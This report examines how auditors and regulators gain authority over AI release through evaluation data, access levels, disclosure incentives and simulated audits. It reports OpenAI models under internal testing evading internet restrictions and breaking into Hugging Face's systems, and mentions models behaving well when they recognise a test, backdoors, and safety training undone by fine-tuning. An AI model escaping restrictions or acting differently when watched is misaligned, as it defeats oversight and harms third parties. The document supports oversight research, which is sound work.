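# External Authority over AI Deployment: Evaluation Data in the Hands of Auditors and Regulators

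## Who decides on release, and what counts as evaluation data

External authority over AI deployment is the power of someone other than the developer to decide, or help decide, whether an AI model goes into use. Such power is still uncommon, and developers usually judge for themselves whether a model is ready, using tests they chose and results they keep. Most proposals for changing this would give an outside body some influence over release by letting it see the results or run its own tests. How much influence it gains depends on what data and access it receives, and on whether its verdict has legal force.

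### How a developer decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each major new model for dangerous ability in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research itself. Each field has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level makes such harm possible in a way that has no ready precedent. Staff send their results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether the group needs more evidence. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group makes a recommendation on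 deployment. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and the board can reverse that decision.

Outsiders have a small role in release decisions. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's capabilities only if it thinks the model warrants a deeper look, and only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion, which it weighs along with other information. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them.

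OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might reach the top threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. The same day, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 text may not describe its procedure for much longer. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 rules required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards fit for that level, so OpenAI itself sets the condition for resuming development.

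Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps the decision in house too. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. They then report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. In some circumstances, outside reviewers read a nearly complete version of the company's risk report and publish their criticism, but they have no veto. Anthropic writes in the same document, though, that it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough.

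State laboratories can evaluate a model without taking over the recommendation on its release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, gave early access to a private security firm and two bodies within the Swiss defence department. One of these bodies examined the model's overall risk, and the other examined its use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The project's own safety and security lead still writes the recommendation on release.

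*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for outsiders to be concerned when developers judge the safety of their own systems. Developers cannot foresee every risk, and competition to sell the product puts pressure on their safety staff to narrow tests or sign off early. The paper also cites two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing the models. These cases are decent evidence that outsiders notice problems insiders miss, but weaker evidence that outsiders have authority, because they don't show what would have happened if a developer had declined to fix anything.

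### Models, deployments and the people who check them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, but Brundage and colleagues also include any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators often want a quantity they can measure before testing begins, such as the amount of computation used in training. Partly for this reason, OpenAI maintains a *Frontier Governance Framework* that depends on legal computation thresholds, separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, which does not use them.

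Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment is release to customers or the public; internal deployment is use inside the company that built the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had not been released, so an authority that could act only on external deployment would have had no occasion to act before the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

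An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Verification is checking whether a particular statement by the developer, such as a figure for training computation, is true. An audit may include both. An auditor here means a body outside the developer that does such work without any state power of its own. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, set conditions or restrict a model. A public institute that tests models only by agreement with their developers falls between the two, because it belongs to the state but cannot compel anyone to cooperate.

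### Four things called evaluation data

When a company says it "shared its evaluation data", it may have handed over any of four things: the test questions, the transcripts and logs of what the model did, the scores and the reports staff wrote from them, or access to the model itself, which lets an outsider produce new data. An invented example shows how much the difference matters.

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards before releasing any model that can complete half of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Its model Larch completes 70, or 35 per cent. The staff write a report recommending release without the extra safeguards.

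An auditor who receives only the report can check that 35 is less than 50, confirm that the recommendation follows from the rule, and compare the figure with last year's model. But she has to trust that the tasks were sensible, that the staff tested the version they mean to release, and that this was the only run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results more fully, includes prompts about whether the results come from a version other than the released one, whether earlier runs went unreported, and what legal or strategic reasons kept results from publication.

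Suppose she also has the tasks and the files needed to run them. She finds that 40 of the tasks are broken and impossible to complete. Without those, Larch's score is 70 out of 160, about 44 per cent, which is closer to the threshold but still below it. If she had only the tasks and not the report, she could have judged whether the test was any good, but she would have learned nothing about Larch.

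The transcripts change the auditor's assessment more. In 60 of the 90 remaining failures, Larch tried and got stuck, while in the other 30 it declined to help with hacking. A refusal is weak evidence about ability, since a determined user may find a way round it. If Larch could have completed none of those 30 tasks, its score stays at 44 per cent; if it could have completed all of them, its score rises to 100 out of 160, or 62.5 per cent. The auditor can now say that the report does not support its conclusion, but not that the opposite conclusion is right.

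To settle that, she needs access to a version of Larch from which the developer has removed the tendency to refuse. She asks for one and runs the 30 tasks again, and it completes 18. The score is now 88 out of 160, or 55 per cent, so Larch needs the extra safeguards under the developer's own rule. An outsider with access only to the public version would have met the same 30 refusals as before. Testing of this kind is already established practice inside companies. OpenAI aims to test versions of its models that almost never refuse, and *Apertus 1.5* does the same for tests that assume a malicious user.

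An auditor with access to Larch can test what it does today, but she cannot reconstruct what the developer saw in earlier runs, or how the model behaved during weeks of internal use, unless someone gives her the logs. Auditors can also have logs without access to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside research groups spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the model involved. Logs are also of little use to an auditor who lacks the time or tools to read them. The incident was so large that the groups had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

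So the four kinds are not cumulative levels, each including the ones before it. A regulator with a full set of reports and an auditor with a login may know quite different things about the same model, and each may be unable to check the other's claims.

### From evidence to enforcement

Between a test result and a model that stays unreleased there are several steps, and a different body may be in charge of each.

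| Step | What happens | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Someone tests the model and records the results | The developer, a private assessor, a government institute |
| Transfer | The holder passes on results, logs or access | The developer, by choice, by contract or under a legal duty; a whistleblower |
| Judgement | Someone weighs the evidence against a standard | An internal safety committee, an auditor, a regulator's technical staff |
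| Decision | Someone approves, refuses or sets conditions | The chief executive, the board, a regulator where the law requires approval |
| Enforcement | Someone makes the decision hold | The board, a regulator, a court |
| Challenge | Someone contests the evidence or the decision | The developer, its staff, an auditor, members of the public with standing in court |

Usually one company fills nearly every row of the table. Outsiders most often take part in production, as testers, and sometimes in judgement. The arrangements for passing their findings on to the later rows are limited. Charnock and colleagues list the routes open to an assessor who discovers something serious inside a company: no formal route, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body. Only the last reliably takes the matter outside the company's control.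 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that external evaluations are increasingly common, but that there is little consensus on how to run them, how far they should reach, or how to disclose and act on the results.

A strong position at one step does not make up for a weak one at another. A regulator that can refuse a release but sees only the developer's summary has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but may have little real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome. An auditor with excellent evidence has the opposite problem if nobody is obliged to listen.

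### The 2023 proposal and what followed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed much of this scheme three years earlier. It argued that industry self-regulation would probably not be enough for models that could endanger public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and several of the companies developing such models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author necessarily endorsed every claim. The paper called for a process for setting safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to ensure compliance.

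Anderljung and colleagues described a range of ways to get developers to meet safety standards. The mildest was voluntary certification. A stronger option was a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites, publicise violations, impose fines and, in bad cases, shut a company out of the market. The strictest was a licence, which would require a developer to show that it met the standards before releasing a model widely, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. They thought a licence for release might not be enough, because a thief could steal a model before release and because companies use models internally first, so they raised the possibility of licensing development too. They were cautious about timing, because licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and a regulator without enough expertise might be captured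 by the industry it was supposed to oversee.

They also sketched how test results might govern release. A model with no severe risk would face no further restriction. If testing found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, the developer could release the model under close monitoring, perhaps for a year. If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer would have to block the dangerous ones. A model with severe risks that nobody could reliably reduce would stay unreleased. Outside experts would test models before release and report their findings to the public or an appropriate regulator. They acknowledged that defining frontier models by danger is awkward, because somebody has to assess a model before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

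By late 2026 outside testing of AI models was under way, and in Britain and the United States it had begun without a licensing law. Government institutes in both countries had tested models before release. Private assessors had too, although Charnock and colleagues note that most of them worked through an external interface, sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. Closer inspection was only beginning. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks probing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The six-day investigation at OpenAI followed in the summer. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a first group of resident assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

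The companies agreed to these visits, but legal duties have also started to appear. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI take on a duty to use independent evaluators, and a 2026 Illinois measure includes a yearly outside audit for large frontier developers. Neither makes a developer wait for permission before release, as the licence envisaged in 2023 would.

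## How holding the evidence shifts the decision

Even under the licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, developers could still control release if nobody else understood the evidence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens in companies. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing. The paper's examples include a board and its managers, a thesis adviser and a student, and a supranational authority and a country, so the argument plausibly extends to a regulator and an AI developer.

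### Who decides when the regulator does not know

Suppose there are several possible plans for a new AI model, such as releasing it to everyone, only to selected customers, or with some functions blocked. The plans look alike until someone investigates them, and some are so bad that neither the regulator nor the developer would pick one at random. The regulator has the right to decide. It learns all the relevant facts with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The developer learns them with probability e.

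If the regulator knows the facts, it chooses the plan it likes best, whatever the developer recommends. If only the developer knows them, it recommends its own favourite, and the regulator accepts because it expects a better result than it would get by guessing or refusing. The developer therefore decides in practice with probability (1 − E)e. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent of cases, though the developer has no formal right to decide. If E rises to 0.6 with e unchanged, the figure falls to 36 per cent.

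The payoffs depend on how far the two sides' interests agree. Let B be the regulator's benefit from its favourite plan, and α the fraction of B that it can expect from the developer's favourite. Let b be the developer's benefit from its own favourite, and β the fraction of b that it can expect from the regulator's. If investigating costs the regulator g(E) and the developer h(e), the expected payoffs are:

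Regulator: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Developer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − h(e)

Each side investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit. For the regulator this means (1 − αe)B = g′(E), so it investigates more when the stakes are higher, when it trusts the developer's preferences less, or when the developer is less likely to find anything. For the developer it means (1 − E)b = h′(e). The developer can use what it learns to get its way only when the regulator doesn't have that knowledge, so the more the regulator learns, the less reason the developer has to investigate.

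This drawback of closer oversight can be large. Suppose the burden of each further bit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, and the developer chooses e = 0.9 when E is 0.2. If E rises to 0.6, the developer halves its effort to 0.45.

| | Regulator decides | Developer decides | Neither knows, so nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| E = 0.6, e still 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
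| E = 0.6, e falls to 0.45 | 60% | 18% | 22% |

The regulator now decides three times as often, but the chance that anyone knows the facts has dropped from 92 to 78 per cent. Leaving aside its own effort, the regulator's expected benefit has gone from 0.2B + 0.72αB to 0.6B + 0.18αB, which is an improvement only if α is below about 0.74. A regulator whose aims are very close to the developer's would therefore do better under the earlier arrangement.

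Some kinds of oversight don't have this drawback. Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with cases in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as tax evasion or embezzlement. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. Verifying a developer's figure for training computation is one such case, but searching for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for depends on initiative. Developers also test their models to fix faults and to sell them. The theory leaves out these motives, so effort would probably fall less than the table shows.

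An ignorant regulator can also refuse what the developer recommends. In the basic theory it has no reason to, because it prefers the developer's favourite plan to no plan. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the plans would leave the regulator worse off than doing nothing. The regulator can then withhold approval until the developer produces evidence that rules out the harmful plan. It must be able to check that evidence, but it does not have to investigate for itself. Frontier AI seems closer to the case in the footnote, since a bad release could be far worse than no release. The 72 per cent therefore understates what the right to refuse is worth to a regulator.

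### When silence counts against a developer

A developer will sometimes hand over evidence without being ordered to, because keeping quiet would look worse. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with a seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number, and the seller can be vague but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers infer that the box has exactly six, because a seller with seven could have got a higher price by promising seven. By the same reasoning, they infer that a seller who promises nothing has an empty box. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

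Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games. One of his examples is a game between a regulated firm and its regulator. The firm has a fixed number of pieces of data and may conceal any of them. If the regulator can detect concealment, it assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the firm does best to reveal everything. Milgrom recognised that being able to detect concealment is an extreme condition, because the regulator must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

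Outsiders usually can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or no news. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's future earnings. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) summarize the explanation. Because a silent manager may have no news, investors don't assume the worst, and some managers with bad news therefore stay silent too. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies the same reasoning to safety testing, where consumers cannot tell a firm that never tested its product from one that tested it and disliked the result.

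A simplified version of their calculation shows how much a developer's decision to publish depends on what the outsider knows. Suppose that a test scores an AI model's danger from 0 to 100, that all scores are equally likely, and that the outsider puts the probability that the developer ran the test at p. Some silent developers never ran the test, and their models have an average danger of 50. The others ran it and got bad scores. The outsider should assume that a silent developer's model has the average danger of this mixed group, so a developer will publish any score lower than that average. The cut-off is 100 × (1 − √(1 − p))/p.

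If the outsider puts the probability that the test took place (p) at 0.5, the cut-off is about 59, and 41 per cent of the developers that ran the test hide their scores. That share falls to 24 per cent if p is 0.9 and to 9 per cent if p is 0.99. Developers stop benefiting from hiding scores only when the outsider is certain that the test took place.

### Making developers list their tests

This is a strong argument for requiring developers to list every test they run, even if they may keep the results private. A reliable list removes doubt about whether a result exists. If a developer lists a hacking test but publishes nothing about it, outsiders can reasonably suspect it went badly.

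However, the list has to be complete, and a private auditor may be unable to confirm that it is. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private certifiers cannot discover whether a firm has information it denies having, while the state has some chance of doing so because it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal penalties.

A duty to disclose can also discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell show that firms have more to gain from testing when disclosure is voluntary, because a firm that tests can hide a bad result and a firm that doesn't test falls under suspicion. Compulsory disclosure removes both incentives. Regulators could make the tests compulsory too, but they would have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A listing duty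 might leave the required AI tests in place but reduce the voluntary ones, which may be the only tests for dangers that regulators haven't thought of.

Economists disagree about how serious this is. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. By contrast, *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* finds that compulsory disclosure can do harm. In its model, outsiders cannot see a firm's research effort, so the firm has to do extra research to convince them, and society may benefit from that extra work. Herresthal (2020) also finds conditions under which a decision-maker is better off when testing is hidden. For dangerous abilities in AI models, too little testing seems the greater worry, because most of the harm would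 fall on people other than the developer. A listing duty therefore looks safer when paired with a core of required tests.

What a developer can prove also affects how much it tries to find out. In an example from *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), an expert wants to persuade a client that a favourable claim is true. Both start out thinking it has a 25 per cent chance of being true. The expert investigates in secret, and can prove to the client only that the chance is at least 50 per cent. The client would respond better to 80 per cent, but the expert has no reason to aim that high, because the proof would look the same. The expert therefore looks for just enough evidence to reach 50 per cent, and the client, realising this, takes the proof to mean exactly 50 per cent. If the expert can also prove a chance of at least 90 per cent, the investigation becomes more demanding. A certificate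 showing only that an AI model passed a minimum standard could likewise give its developer little reason to learn more than the standard requires.

Asking for everything also has problems. Grossman thought broad disclosure laws could help buyers who do not know what to ask, for example when a house could have many different defects. But sellers who fear being sued for an omission may bury the important facts in irrelevant ones. Milgrom found that if a buyer can take in only some of the results, the seller will present the most favourable ones. An outsider with a full list and little time should therefore choose which results to read rather than let the developer choose.

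### Five ways to divide the work

These theories help to compare five arrangements for deciding on release.

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who holds it | Who judges it | Who can stop release | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and decides | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, on a timetable it sets |
| An auditor tests and the developer decides | Auditor and developer | Developer; auditor in part | Auditor, then developer | Developer | Developer, which may limit the auditor's time |
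| An auditor's finding triggers a regulator's power | Auditor and developer | Developer; auditor in part; regulator after a finding | Auditor, then regulator | Developer; regulator after a finding | Developer if release waits for the auditor or regulator; the public if it does not |
| A regulator can demand evidence and restrict the model after release | Mainly the developer | Developer; regulator on demand | Regulator | Developer before release; regulator can only restrict afterwards | The public, while the regulator investigates |
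| The developer needs approval before release | Developer, perhaps with an auditor | Developer and regulator | Regulator | Developer or regulator | Developer and waiting customers |

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an auditor with good evidence but no power has little influence. When the developer has the right to decide, it follows the auditor's advice only if the auditor knows the facts and the developer does not. This happens with probability (1 − e)E, where e is the developer's probability of knowing the facts and E is the auditor's. If e is 0.9 and E is 0.6, the auditor gets its way in 6 per cent of cases. If the auditor had the right to decide and both probabilities stayed the same, it would get its way in 60 per cent. In the additional 54 per cent of cases, both sides know the facts. Real auditors may have more influence than this if they are free to publish what they find, since a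 developer might change its plans to avoid embarrassment.

If an auditor's finding can trigger a regulator's power, the regulator does not have to investigate every model itself, and developers may be less discouraged from investigating. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can preserve subordinates' initiative by earning a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. A legal trigger limited to serious findings could reassure developers in a similar way. However, the regulator then depends on the auditor to notice the problem and report it.

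Waiting until after release has an advantage because some evidence does not exist earlier. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses activities whose effects become clearer only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. That cost protects the developer from intervention. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the boss lets a project start and stops it only if the gain from stopping it exceeds the cost. If withdrawing an AI model would deprive the public of services worth 50, a regulator might act to prevent harm of 200 but would tolerate harm of 20. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

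Approval before release and restriction after it differ mainly in whether an AI model is in use while the regulator doesn't know enough to decide. An approval rule keeps it out of use, as in the last column of the earlier table, while a power to restrict leaves it in use. A slow regulator costs the developer money under an approval rule and exposes the public to risk under a power to restrict. Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, compare approval, withdrawal and legal liability, and conclude that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. They have fields such as product safety and antitrust in mind, and how far their advice applies to AI depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to refuse a safe one.

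A regulator with the power of approval can still approve whatever it receives. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with more subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that a boss checks less thoroughly when a product will soon be obsolete. An agency that reviews many developers' models, each with a successor due in a few months, would face both problems. Adding regulators doesn't necessarily help. Regulators with the same aims may leave the investigating to one another. If their aims differ, a developer may be able to exploit their disagreements, although giving each regulator a veto makes refusal more likely.

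The right to refuse may also make developers less candid. In the theory, unless β is greater than e, a subordinate won't volunteer information that would make the boss's investigation easier. A developer with e = 0.9 would therefore help the regulator learn more only if it expected the regulator's favourite plan to give it more than 90 per cent of its best payoff. A developer that keeps the right to decide has no such reason to withhold information, although Aghion and Tirole doubted that this would always be true in more realistic versions of the theory. This is an argument for voluntary testing by government institutes, at least while developers and governments disagree about what is safe.

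### What the theory leaves out

Aghion and Tirole assume that an investigation reveals either everything or nothing, and that one side can check the other's hard evidence instantly and at no cost. AI evaluation data rarely fit these assumptions. Like the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator could receive more files than it has time to read, and so still have a low E. The theory also does not account for people who are confident but wrong. If an AI model behaves well because it recognises a test, the developer and the regulator may both believe they know the facts when neither does.

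Disclosure theory relies on outsiders being suspicious enough to treat a missing result as bad news. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which some participants played researchers who could select their samples to win approval, and others played the evaluators who granted it. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. Real regulators might likewise fail to draw the right inference from a missing result, and developers would then have less reason to publish.

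Finally, these theories assume that whoever has the right to decide gets what they choose. A real developer might release a model without approval and accept the fine, or challenge a refusal in court. It might also keep using the model internally, where the regulator has no power or cannot see what is happening. A government might overrule its own regulator. In any of these cases, a regulator could know everything about a model (E = 1) and still fail to stop its release or use.

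## How much access, data and computing power an outside evaluator needs

An outside evaluator of an AI model usually learns only part of the truth, whereas Aghion and Tirole treat an investigation as revealing either everything or nothing. How much she learns depends on how much of the model's inner workings she can see, what the developer tells her about the model, how many tests she can run and how long she has. The public debate has mostly been about the first of these.

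### What each level of access shows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers fixed by training), its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input) and its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the result). "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues note that white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access, but that outside-the-box access is separate.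 An evaluator could therefore have a model's weights without knowing how the developer trained it.

Black-box testing can prove that a model does something dangerous, because one example is enough, but it can't prove that the model never does, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Even testing a single input can take many attempts. If a model gives a particular harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the interface reports the probability of that answer, the evaluator can read it after a single attempt.

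Gradients help an evaluator search for inputs that make the model fail, because they show which changes bring a failure closer. This is harder with text than with images, since words can't change by tiny amounts, but researchers have found workarounds. Casper and colleagues point out that white-box searches on open models produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models.

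A model's activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' political views. A black-box tester could only collect conversations in which the model didn't pander. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because the model could hardly pander to a view that its activations didn't represent. They acknowledge that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

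Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. Researchers have undone almost all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. An evaluator who can do the same can learn what someone who stole the weights, or a customer allowed to fine-tune the model, could do with it.

Outside-the-box information makes the other kinds of access more useful. The developer's test results show an evaluator what the developer has already tested. Its code can save her weeks of searching for the right fine-tuning settings, and help from its technical staff has a similar benefit. Training data can also reveal problems directly. For example, outside researchers found child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets.

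The names of these levels are not standardized. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a version of the model without refusals as black-box access, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box, while Brundage and colleagues class both fine-tuning and the model without refusals as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. Because "grey-box access" could mean several things, a contract that promises it should list what the evaluator will receive.

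In the forensics paper, the typical white-box investigator is the developer, and the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator called in after an incident. The regulator may therefore start with less access than the developer, despite having more legal power.

### Time and technical information

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, information and time for outside evaluators, but does not specify what kind of access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including the one below it.

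| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, including to versions without refusals; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; output probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; safeguards and their performance; brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings for tools and data access | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts |
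| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

They read Level 1 as the minimum under the code, but accept that others could read it differently. In January 2026 they thought Level 2 was clearly feasible for developers. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

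The code's 20 business days are far more than some evaluators have had. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build the tools a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat failed runs. But a longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the version tested is not the one released.

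Evaluators may also get little technical information. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful only if the evaluator trusts it, whereas she could check full transcripts herself.

Charnock and colleagues write that access, information and time "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that white-box methods might find. But they also say that deeper access can partly make up for limited time, because evaluators who can see output probabilities need fewer samples to make precise estimates. Experiments are needed to find out how far one can replace another.

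### Three simulated audits

In an experiment reported in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives what an auditor would see and is trained to give a verdict. They varied the probe's depth of access to the audited model, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and its number of adjustable parameters, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

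| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Yes-or-no prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Yes-or-no prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Reply text; summary of word probabilities; six hidden layers |
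| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated fairness gap and the true one. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie, or manipulated answer, as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

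For **fairness**, data and computing power mattered most. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where a gap of 1 means the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Basic statistics helps explain this. Suppose an auditor compares average answers for two groups of equal size, and half of the model's answers are yes. With n queries in total, her standard error is about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100. Her main problem is the sample size, and seeing the model's activations does little to solve it.

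**Manipulated answers.** The simulated developer ran the model on a different input and reported that response as if it were the answer to the auditor's query. To make the swap hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose a similar input that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. A probe given only the prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of how much data or computing power it had.

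Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to roughly 0.69. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input keeps traces of what the model actually processed. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

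The result also depends on how skilfully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues simulated cheating by choosing the nearest input with the opposite prediction, ignoring confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect it almost perfectly. They did not test a developer that invents false activations, which could be harder to catch.

For the test on lies, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a language model judged whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city." Some system prompts asked the model to be truthful and others told it to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the system prompt. With the largest probe, the average AUROC across the four models was as follows.

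| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the benefit of deeper access came from the hidden layer closest to the output. Computing power mattered little. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best neural probes in almost every case.

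### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves, each joining combinations of resources that give equally good audits. In the lie test, 3,000 transcripts with text alone gave an AUROC of 0.86, and 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave 0.87. These two points lie close to the same curve, so an auditor without word probabilities could make up for them with about three times as many transcripts.

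More transcripts and word probabilities could not make up for the evaluator's lack of access to a hidden layer. Even 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. In the manipulation test, an auditor who saw only predictions gained nothing from extra queries, so the level curves run parallel to the query axis.

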